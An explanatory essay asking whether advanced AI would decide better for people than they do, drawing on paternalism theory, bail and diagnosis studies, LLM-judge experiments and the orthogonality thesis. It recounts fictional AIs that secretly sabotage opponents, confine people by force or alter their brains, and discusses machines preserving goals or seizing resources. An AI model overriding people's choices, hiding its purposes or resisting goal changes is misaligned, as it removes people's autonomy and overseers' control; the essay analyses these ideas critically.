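# Whether advanced AI will make better decisions for people than people do, including restricting them for their own safety

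## The claim that machines will judge better, and the fear of being confined for safety

People regularly make decisions for other people. Parents choose schools for their children, doctors treat unconscious patients, and courts appoint guardians for adults who can no longer manage their affairs. Some of these decisions restrict people to keep them safe. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether a machine at least as intelligent as a human would make such decisions better than people do.

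Some people expect advanced AI to make better decisions for people than they make themselves, because it would know more and make fewer mistakes. Others fear that it would take away people's freedom in order to protect them. Both could be right, because a machine that foresaw accidents more accurately than any person could also find more occasions to intervene.

### The claim

The strongest version of the claim is that a machine with greater intelligence, more information and no fatigue would make fewer errors than people do, and would therefore decide better for them. People who decide for others are often tired, know only some of the relevant facts, and lean toward conclusions that suit themselves. They might also decide differently next week on the same facts.

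The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2019) made an unusually bold version of the claim in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. He argued that the main problem with people is noise, meaning that they respond differently when shown the same thing twice. A program that observed an individual's choices would, he wrote, "make better choices for the individual" because it would be free of noise. He cited research in which researchers ask clinicians for many predictions, then fit a simple equation to each clinician's judgements rather than to the outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, because it consistently weighs the facts the way the clinician usually does.

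A standard formula shows how far this finding reaches. For repeated judgements of one case,

expected squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between the average judgement and the truth, and variance is the scatter around that average. A program that has learned a person's average choice removes the scatter and keeps the bias. If a man always underestimates his risk of falling, the program will underestimate it too, only more steadily. Kahneman went well beyond noise, however. He saw no reason to reserve the evaluation of outcomes for humans, and he expected a robot that had learned enough to be wiser than people because it would take a broader view. For this he offered a prediction and no experiment.

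A milder version of the claim leaves the decision with the person. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a moral adviser that the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018. This software would work out what follows from a person's own stated values, using more information than any human expert could handle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary in the *principle of epistemic deference* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should follow its judgement whenever feasible. This argument is about beliefs, and a true belief that someone will fall on the stairs doesn't settle whether to stop him from climbing them.

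Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, extend the claim to ethics. They argue that powerful machines need goals that match human values, but that people do rather poorly by the standards they would want a machine to meet. People favour their own groups and ignore the suffering of strangers, and a powerful machine that copied this conduct would amplify it. Price and Vold conclude that we should want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". They expect such machines to be better than people at working out how to act morally, provided that someone can first tell them what to aim for. Much depends on that condition, and Price and Vold concede that people are confused about their ideals and that communities differ over them. If the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, more intelligence would not by itself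 supply the missing instructions.

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how close current systems are to human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of test results. Three weeks earlier, in the same publication, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had answered "not yet" when asking whether AI could do their own organisation's work, after a trial of six models on 11 realistic tasks. Forecasts differ by more than two decades. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the investor Nathan Benaich's "AGI 2027", which doesn't define the term, with an expert panel's median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. None of these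 figures measures whether a system can tell what is good for a particular person.

### The fear, in three stories

Price and Vold worry about what could happen if machines succeed in behaving ethically, as well as if they fail. Machines that behaved better than people do might discourage moral lapses that people now take for granted, and might do it so skilfully that nobody noticed the restrictions. Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", a kind of life that fiction writers had imagined long before.

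In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Almost everything people do carries some risk, so the humanoids forbid any activity that might be dangerous and scrutinise the rest. They operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. The main character ends up sitting with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his infancy on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib when he needed to get out and crawl. He felt trapped by people he loved and so could not hate.

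In Isaac Asimov's fiction, the First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure people or stand by while they get hurt, and it takes priority over obeying orders. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity, and they calculate that humanity would come to harm without them. They therefore introduce small economic errors that damage their opponents, and hide the purpose to avoid anger and resistance. People remain physically free, but they have lost control of their future and only a few of them know it.

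In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a similar reading of the law leads to the open use of force. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, concludes that people will cause their own extinction if left unchecked. Robots under its control impose a curfew on American cities and fight people who refuse to go indoors.

These plots illustrate the fear, but they aren't evidence of how a real system will behave, because the writers chose how their machines would interpret a directive. The plots do suggest a mechanism that researchers can examine, in which a capable machine has a duty to prevent harm, the duty outranks people's wishes, and nothing limits how far the machine may go in carrying it out.

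Designers of AI now face a milder form of the problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, treats as unresolved the question of when a system may constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing. It also raises the question of who has the standing to define flourishing. Some would go much further. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has proposed an "AI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

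### Paternalism and confinement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes they will be better off. The interference need not be physical. Lying and withholding information can qualify, and Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* includes manipulation in general. A machine that people consult all day could therefore interfere a good deal without confining anyone.

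Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary. Hard paternalism at least sometimes allows it even when the person knows the facts and chooses freely. John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge shows the difference. A bystander can't warn him because they don't share a language. A soft paternalist would hold the man back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist might keep holding him back even if he knew about the damage and still wanted to cross.

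A motorcycle helmet law passed solely for riders' benefit is hard paternalism toward riders who know the danger and would still rather feel the wind in their hair, because it interferes with their informed choice. A rider's welfare is how well his life goes for him. Theories differ on what welfare consists in (pleasure, getting what one wants, goods such as health), so they differ on how much feeling the wind should count. A rider has autonomy when he governs his own life by his own judgement and values. Suppose that he is seventy-five, his reactions have slowed, and his family is discussing whether he should give up riding. The licensing rules permit him to ride, and the accident figures are inconclusive. The family faces a judgement call, which is a decision that rules and facts do not settle and on which competent people disagree.

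*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets out two objections to paternalism. The practical objection is that, over time, a society that allows paternalism will usually lose more from it than it gains, or at least gain less than it would by ruling paternalism out altogether. A machine that judged well enough might overcome this objection. The other objection is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not the consequences are good, and accuracy alone does not answer it.

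Protective confinement restricts where a person may go to keep that person safe, as when a court commits a man to hospital because he may kill himself. Quarantine confines the carrier of a dangerous infection to protect other people. A person's willingness to risk their own health is a reason not to confine them for their own safety, but it has little force against quarantine, because they cannot consent on their neighbours' behalf.

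In arguments about machines, it is easy to confuse restricting people for their own good with restricting them to protect others. Williamson's humanoids confine people for their own good. VIKI's curfew and the sabotage by Asimov's Machines are meant to protect humanity at large, partly from the people they restrict, so an argument against paternalism only partly applies to them. Price and Vold observe that losing a freedom can be progress, and give as examples the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants. All three restrictions protect someone other than the person restrained, so they do not show that anyone should restrain a competent adult for his own sake.

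### The steps of a decision made for someone else

An older man lives alone, falls often and refuses to move into care. His family and his doctor must decide what to do, and an AI system might one day advise them or decide in their place. The decision has five steps that require different abilities.

The first step is to make at least two forecasts: what will happen to the man if he stays, and what will happen if he moves. His record of falls helps with the first forecast but much less with the second, since he may also fall in a care home, or lose heart there. Kahneman's finding about noise applies most directly to this step. Someone can later check the forecasts against what happens, at least for the course he takes.

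A forecast can't guide a decision until someone sets an aim. In an AI system, the aim is an objective, the quantity that its builders design or train it to increase. If the objective is to have as few falls as possible, the best plan may be to keep the man in a chair. If the objective is to give him as many days as possible that he finds worth having, the best plan may be to leave him in his own kitchen. The same estimate of his chance of breaking a hip can therefore support either plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if a person's good includes respect for him as an independent agent, then whether overriding him leaves him better off is partly a question of values, so more data on fractures cannot settle it.

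The next step is to learn what the man wants. His refusal is strong evidence, but it may be incomplete. He may be picturing a care home as he last saw one decades ago, or he may understand the choice and prefer the risk. If his family thinks he is making a mistake, they need to know by what standard. Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., a rider paralysed from the neck down by a fall from a horse. He asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, although two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death over life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse can appeal to Mr. R.'s own long-held values. In contrast, a physician who gives blood to an unwilling Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religious beliefs mistaken is applying a standard that is not the patient's own.

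Either pattern could fit the older man. He may always have told his children that he would move once he could no longer manage the stairs, in which case they can cite his own words when he refuses. Or they may care more about his safety than he does. Ben-Moshe thinks interference is easier to justify when it rests on the person's own values, but grants that nobody can be certain that a person's earlier statements reveal who they truly are. Mr. R. may have changed his mind because he now knows what paralysis is like.

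Even with good forecasts, a sensible aim and clear wishes, someone must decide whether to overrule him. A soft paternalist would check that he understands the danger and that nobody is pressuring him, then leave the decision to him even if they disagreed with it. A hard paternalist would move him against his wishes if the danger were great enough. People who agree on every fact about his health can still disagree about whether to overrule him. If he also leaves the gas on in a block of flats, his neighbours' safety is a separate reason to act, even if moving would do him no good.

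The last step is to intervene, and how to do it matters as much as whether to do it. A relative can fit a rail beside the bath or arrange a daily visit. Someone can sign him up for an alarm service that he is free to cancel. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would call this a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that forbids nothing and barely changes economic incentives. An AI system in his home could remind him to use his walking frame, phone his daughter, or keep the front door locked on an icy morning. The same estimate of his risk could lead to any of these measures. He can ignore the reminder and cancel the alarm, but he cannot get past the locked door unless the system, or someone with authority over it, lets him out.

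## Forecasting what will happen to a person

Before the older man's family can decide whether he should move, someone has to estimate how likely he is to fall again if he stays at home. His doctor could read his notes, watch him cross the room, talk to his daughter and form an impression. A nurse could instead score him on a form, adding points for each fall in the past year, for taking sleeping pills and for poor eyesight, then look up what share of people with the same score fell within twelve months.

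Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* calls the doctor's approach the clinical method and the nurse's the mechanical method. A clinician combines the facts by informal reflection, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. The mechanical method combines them by a fixed procedure, such as an equation, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. Both methods can use the same observations. If the doctor notices that the man shuffles when he walks, a formula can include that too, as long as the form has a box for it.

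A statistical forecast begins with the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole group. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people of the man's age fall in a given year, and that the figure rises to 60 among those who fell twice the year before. He fell twice last year, so the forecast for him is 60%. That is the rate for people who share his age and history of falls, and it can be correct for the group even if he never falls again.

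### Formulas against clinicians

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about twenty studies, on outcomes such as college grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, combined the results of 136 studies of human health or behaviour. Forecasts made by formula were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' forecasts. Depending on how the researchers ran the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two methods were about equally accurate, and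 the formula's only advantage was its lower cost.

Kahneman's equations copy a clinician's bias along with the clinician's judgements. Researchers usually fit a forecasting formula to recorded outcomes instead. If doctors underestimate how often sleeping pills lead to falls, a formula fitted to recorded falls can correct the mistake. It will still reproduce any errors in the records, such as unreported falls.

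Meehl also gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the equation. But experts who are free to overrule a formula may see too many cases as exceptions of this kind. Overruling it improves the forecasts only if the experts are right more often than the formula in the cases where they overrule it.

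Untrained people can sometimes predict about as accurately as a formula. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. The paper reports a similar near-tie when researchers repeated the experiment, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants were no longer told after each answer whether they were right. Doctors and judges seldom get such quick feedback.

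Accuracy figures like these are hard to interpret without the base rate. If 16 of every 100 defendants would misbehave, a forecaster who predicted that none would misbehave would be right 84% of the time without identifying any of the 16.

### Bail, and the outcomes that nobody observes

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial or must wait in jail. These bail decisions are an unusually clean test of forecasting because they depend so heavily on one prediction, which is what the defendant would do if released.

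In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their program predicted crime from each defendant's age, charges and criminal record, using a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. By crime, the researchers mainly meant failure to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. They then simulated jailing the defendants whom the program ranked as riskiest first. This policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce the share in jail by up to 41.9% without changing crime.

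To produce such figures, researchers have to deal with the selective-labels problem, which is that a judge's decision determines which outcomes get recorded. The court finds out whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases him. If she detains him, the records show no misconduct, but he had no opportunity for any, so nobody knows what he would have done.

Suppose that an algorithm would release everyone with a low risk score. Judges released 80 of 100 such defendants, and 8 of those 80, or 10%, got into trouble. The rate under the algorithm's policy could be different, because the algorithm would also have released the 20 people the judges held. The rate for all 100 would be between 8%, if none of those 20 got into trouble, and 28%, if all of them did. Perhaps the judges had a good reason to hold them, such as threats against a witness that the score left out, and half would have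 got into trouble. The rate would then be 18%, which is eight percentage points higher than the rate among the people the judges released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, state the problem formally. Let Y\* be 1 for a defendant who would misbehave if released and 0 for one who would not, and let s be the highest score at which the algorithm recommends release. Then

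selection bias = E[Y\* | score ≤ s] − E[Y\* | score ≤ s, released],

where E stands for the average. In the example this is 18% minus 10%. The bias disappears if the judges' choices are unrelated to how defendants with those scores would behave. But that would mean that the judges knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is exactly what the researchers want to find out, so they cannot assume it.

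The uncertainty is large in practice. When Angelova and colleagues filled the gaps in their data using the most and least favourable assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

Researchers can narrow the range if courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 85 of every 100 people and strict judges release 75. Kleinberg and colleagues start with the 85 released by lenient judges, remove the ten whom the program ranks as riskiest, and compare the remaining 75 with the 75 whom strict judges released. They don't have to guess how detained people would have behaved, because everyone in the comparison was released and has a record. However, this method cannot show what would happen if a court freed the people whom even lenient judges detain. To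 calculate their largest simulated gains, the researchers had to use the conduct of similar released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues extrapolate across judges instead. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, a judge who releases 80% sees 10% of them misbehave, and a judge who releases 90% sees 12%. If the trend continues in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see 14%. This estimate covers the whole group, including people no judge would release, but its accuracy depends on the assumed trend. The researchers got similar results with different curves.

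One study covered 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule the points system, and did so in about 12% of the cases where it recommended release and more than half of those where it recommended detention.

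A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct whether or not she is good at forecasting, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random.

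The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They probably did better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Each judge's report included details that did not count toward the score, such as a full description of the charges, homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said that they considered defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case had no bearing on the risk posed by the next defendant.

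The study also tests Kahneman's claim that a model of a person will outperform that person. The researchers built a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to both the judges and the machine. This model did better than the weaker judges, as Kahneman would expect, but worse than the better ones, so replacing the better judges with a more consistent model of themselves would have made the forecasts worse.

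Evidence from other professions is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendation hired worse employees, and in which many doctors departed from guidelines for a heart condition with no measurable benefit to patients. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit.

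Giving a human the final decision doesn't guarantee an independent check on the machine. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defense. A doctor who let the older man go home against a machine's advice would not have that defense.

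### Language models against doctors and forecasters

The formulas above use a fixed list of facts. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can read the case notes, so it can use some of the details that a points system leaves out, if somebody wrote them down.

AI systems' diagnoses can be checked against known answers. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The system received a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until it settled on a diagnosis. It reached the published diagnosis in about 80% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20% on a subset. However, the doctors were generalists and worked without colleagues, reference books or the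 internet. The cases were also far more unusual than those a family doctor usually sees.

Choosing a treatment depends more on judgement. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five written cases with or without GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. The scores measure how closely the answers matched what a panel of experts thought was important, and the study did not measure effects on patients.

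*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an LLM that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors later reviewed a sample of the records and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the LLM. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Fewer errors in the records should eventually mean healthier patients, but the study was not able to show this.

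Forecasting tournaments don't need experts to mark the answers, because forecasts are scored against what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal cups in which people and AI systems give probabilities for outcomes over the following months, such as election results and economic figures. In the summer 2025 cup, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth. In 2026, an AI system won one of the cups.

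Metaculus scores forecasters by how much probability they put on what later happens, compared with others who answered the same question. If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and her only rival gives it 60%, she gains 100 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 41 points, when the event happens and loses 100 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 139 points, when it doesn't. Because this rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, a system cannot win consistently by making bold guesses. But one season covers only a few dozen questions, so luck can strongly affect who comes first.

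The victory is good evidence that AI systems can forecast public events about as well as strong human forecasters. Everyone in the tournament can read much the same news, so nobody has the advantage that a daughter has when she forecasts her father's behaviour. The organisers also choose questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, so it would be hard to include one about whether the man will be glad in two years that he moved.

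### Language models against judges

Judging is one way to study decisions that require more than a forecast. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges already use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture by law professor Eric Posner in April 2026.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should legally have affected the decision.

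GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and were unaffected by sympathy, as law students' decisions had been. The professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. The experiment gives only a rough picture of how judges behave, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, with about eight for each.

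Another experiment concerned the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule ties the outcome to a definite fact, such as the state where a road accident happened. A standard asks for a weighing, such as which state has the closest connection to the accident. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) tested how far the law guided federal judges who had to decide which state's law applied, and found that it mattered less than expected. The University of Chicago Law School reports that when Posner and his collaborators later gave the problem to AI models, the models applied the law consistently and without mistakes. The human judges had reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

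Posner does not conclude that the machine is the better judge. He pointed out in the lecture that law students, like the machine, apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students on the bench. Experienced judges may depart from a rule because they can see that it gives a bad result in a particular case. But a judge may also sympathize with a defendant only because the defendant reminds him of his friends. The war crimes experiment can show that sympathy influenced the judges, but not whether it improved their rulings.

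*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with written cases, covering about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances, while the LLMs largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the LLMs to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

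So whoever wrote the instruction in these experiments had already made much of the decision. A human judge told to follow the law will still hesitate over a result she finds cruel. An instruction to keep care home residents safe could have a similar effect if a model treated it in the same all-or-nothing way, but these experiments did not test that.

Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the LLMs' decisions than in people's, which supports one part of Kahneman's claim. But consistency can depend on how the question is put. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested LLMs on whether a legal text applies to a set of facts, given how an ordinary speaker would understand the text. An American appeals judge had used an AI model this way to ask whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as landscaping under an insurance policy. Changing the format of the question could lead a model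 to a wildly different conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. A model may therefore answer one wording consistently and still give the opposite answer to another. If the older man and his son describe the same situation differently, they may get different advice.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes a bolder claim, suggesting that well-prompted LLMs can deliver more accurate criminal sentences than judges. It used the average of several judges' sentences as its benchmark, while granting that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every LLM in the study came closer to that average than the judges themselves did. The paper argues that a model that beats the judges on this benchmark is also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

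The models' closeness to the judges' average shows that they are less erratic than judges, but it would show that they are more accurate only if the judges were right on average. Suppose the right sentence is three years, but the judges share a bias and their sentences average five years, with a standard deviation of two. The average judge's squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, or 4 + 4 = 8. A model that always recommends six years is only one year from the judges' average, closer than a typical judge, yet its squared error is 9. A model that always recommends four years is just as close to the average, but its squared error is 1.

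### From better forecasts to judgement calls

An optimist might argue that if machines already forecast better than most judges and diagnose better than many doctors, they will soon make better judgement calls too. This is true when people disagree only about a forecast. If the man's children disagree only about whether he will break a hip this winter, a better estimate would end the argument. Many family disputes that sound like clashes of values may be disagreements about forecasts.

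The case for relying on a forecaster is much weaker when people disagree about how much each outcome matters. Angelova and colleagues chose bail because the law in the city they studied gave judges one narrow, measurable goal, which was to release most people while keeping misconduct low. They observe that sentencing and college admissions are harder to study this way because decision-makers may have several goals at once. Even excellent predictions of each result don't determine the right balance between punishment and mercy. The same problem applies to the care home decision.

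If no outcome shows whether a sentence was right, then no outcome shows that judges' discretion beats a model's rigidity either. Researchers can still check whether a decision-maker treats like cases alike, notices facts that matter, and gives reasons that other people can examine. LLMs would do well on some of these tests, and they write polished opinions. But Posner doubts that the reasons an LLM gives are what produced its decision. He acknowledges a similar gap in human judges between how they justify their rulings and how they reach them. He still prefers a person for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

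Missing information is a more practical obstacle. The best bail judges outperformed an algorithm because they used facts it didn't have. Relatives often know such facts. The man's daughter may know that both falls happened while he was carrying coal upstairs, and that he has since bought an electric heater. An LLM could take this into account if she told it, but a points system could not. The LLM would then depend on her for the most important fact, and on her to report it honestly even if she wanted him to move.

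The selective-labels problem also gets worse as protection becomes more common. If families move every high-risk person into care, researchers will have no recent data on how such people fare at home and will have to rely on old data or on people who differ from those who moved. Suicide forecasts have the same problem when doctors admit the people who seem most at risk. If a system wrongly predicted that the older man would have a serious fall at home, and he moved into a care home as a result, no one would find out that the prediction was wrong, and the move would seem to have prevented a fall.

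## Whether intelligence brings good aims, and how a safety aim leads to confinement

Even a perfect forecast of the older man's falls wouldn't determine what a machine should aim for. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right aim for itself, in which case its designers could worry less about exactly what they ask for. But if a machine can be highly intelligent and still have a bad aim, more intelligence only makes it better at pursuing that aim.

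### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument against this hope is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal, such as saving money to buy a motorcycle, is a step toward something else.

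Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that nearly any level of this skill can be combined with nearly any goal. A route planner that finds the fastest way for an ambulance to reach a house will find the slowest way if a programmer reverses one sign in its code, using the same map and arithmetic. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

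The thesis can seem odd because the most intelligent beings we know are all human, and humans share many motives. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who had nearly identical brains even though their personalities seem very different. An artificial mind need not have any human motives. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

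One objection is that a very intelligent mind would learn what is right and be moved to act on it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On his view, a machine could believe it was wrong to lock the older man in and still do it. Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be superb at planning without ever forming moral beliefs.

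Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit to argue that someone can be intelligent without being reasonable. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still plan his weeks brilliantly. Similarly, a care system could give no weight to liberty and still be excellent at preventing falls.

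The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not show that a machine is likely to have bad aims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then overstate the chance of hostile AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls stories about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. In evolved creatures the two are linked, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is weaker evidence about a machine that did not evolve. An LLM is an intermediate case, because it did not evolve but learned from text written by people who did.

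### Whether a machine would improve its own aims

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge the use of the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could destroy humanity. The usual argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means different things in these two premises. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence covers the full range of human abilities, including the ability to think about ethics. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

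Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a chess computer that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined. Its goal is to play chess as well as possible, and it might conclude that the safest way to do so is to take over all energy supplies or kill everyone. To reach that conclusion, it has to reason about the world beyond the chessboard. They ask why a machine that could do this would not also consider whether winning is so important. An adult playing a young child may decide to lose, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Similarly, a care system that could foresee how a man would react to a locked door could presumably also consider whether preventing a fall was worth locking it.

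In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent machine could ask such a question, but points out that its only standard for answering would be its existing goal. His example is a machine that makes paperclips, but the same reasoning applies to one that prevents falls. That machine would compare how many falls it could prevent by keeping its goal or by adopting a gentler one. Keeping the goal would nearly always prevent more falls, so the machine would keep it. Bostrom also expects most agents to protect their final goals, since an agent is less likely to achieve a goal that it no longer has.

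In some exceptional cases, an AI would have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip machine unless it agrees to care about ecosystems instead, and offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees because this leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that such cases refute only a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak form requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. Bostrom mentions another exception, an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate, but somebody would have to give it that goal first.

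Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström suspects this is partly because people are unsure of their final goals, so they try different ones until something suits them. A machine with a single clear goal would not have this uncertainty. But a machine that learned from human text might be as confused about its goals as people are, and reflection might then change them for better or worse.

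The dispute also depends on what "bad" means. Suppose the care system considers the sentence "Locking a man in is bad, other things being equal." If "bad" means "leads to more falls", the sentence is false, because the number of falls is among the things held equal. Häggström observes that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false sentence, such as "The moon is made of green cheese", so a more intelligent system would be less likely to accept this one. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the system could know that the sentence is true and still have no reason to care.

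Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's goals. Häggström argues that even if this is true, it doesn't by itself mean that intelligence brings good aims. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but doesn't rule it out. He admits that if they are, a machine could not keep a goal like making paperclips, so his argument about goals would fail. Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind could have moral insight without any motive to follow it. They cite Immanuel Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

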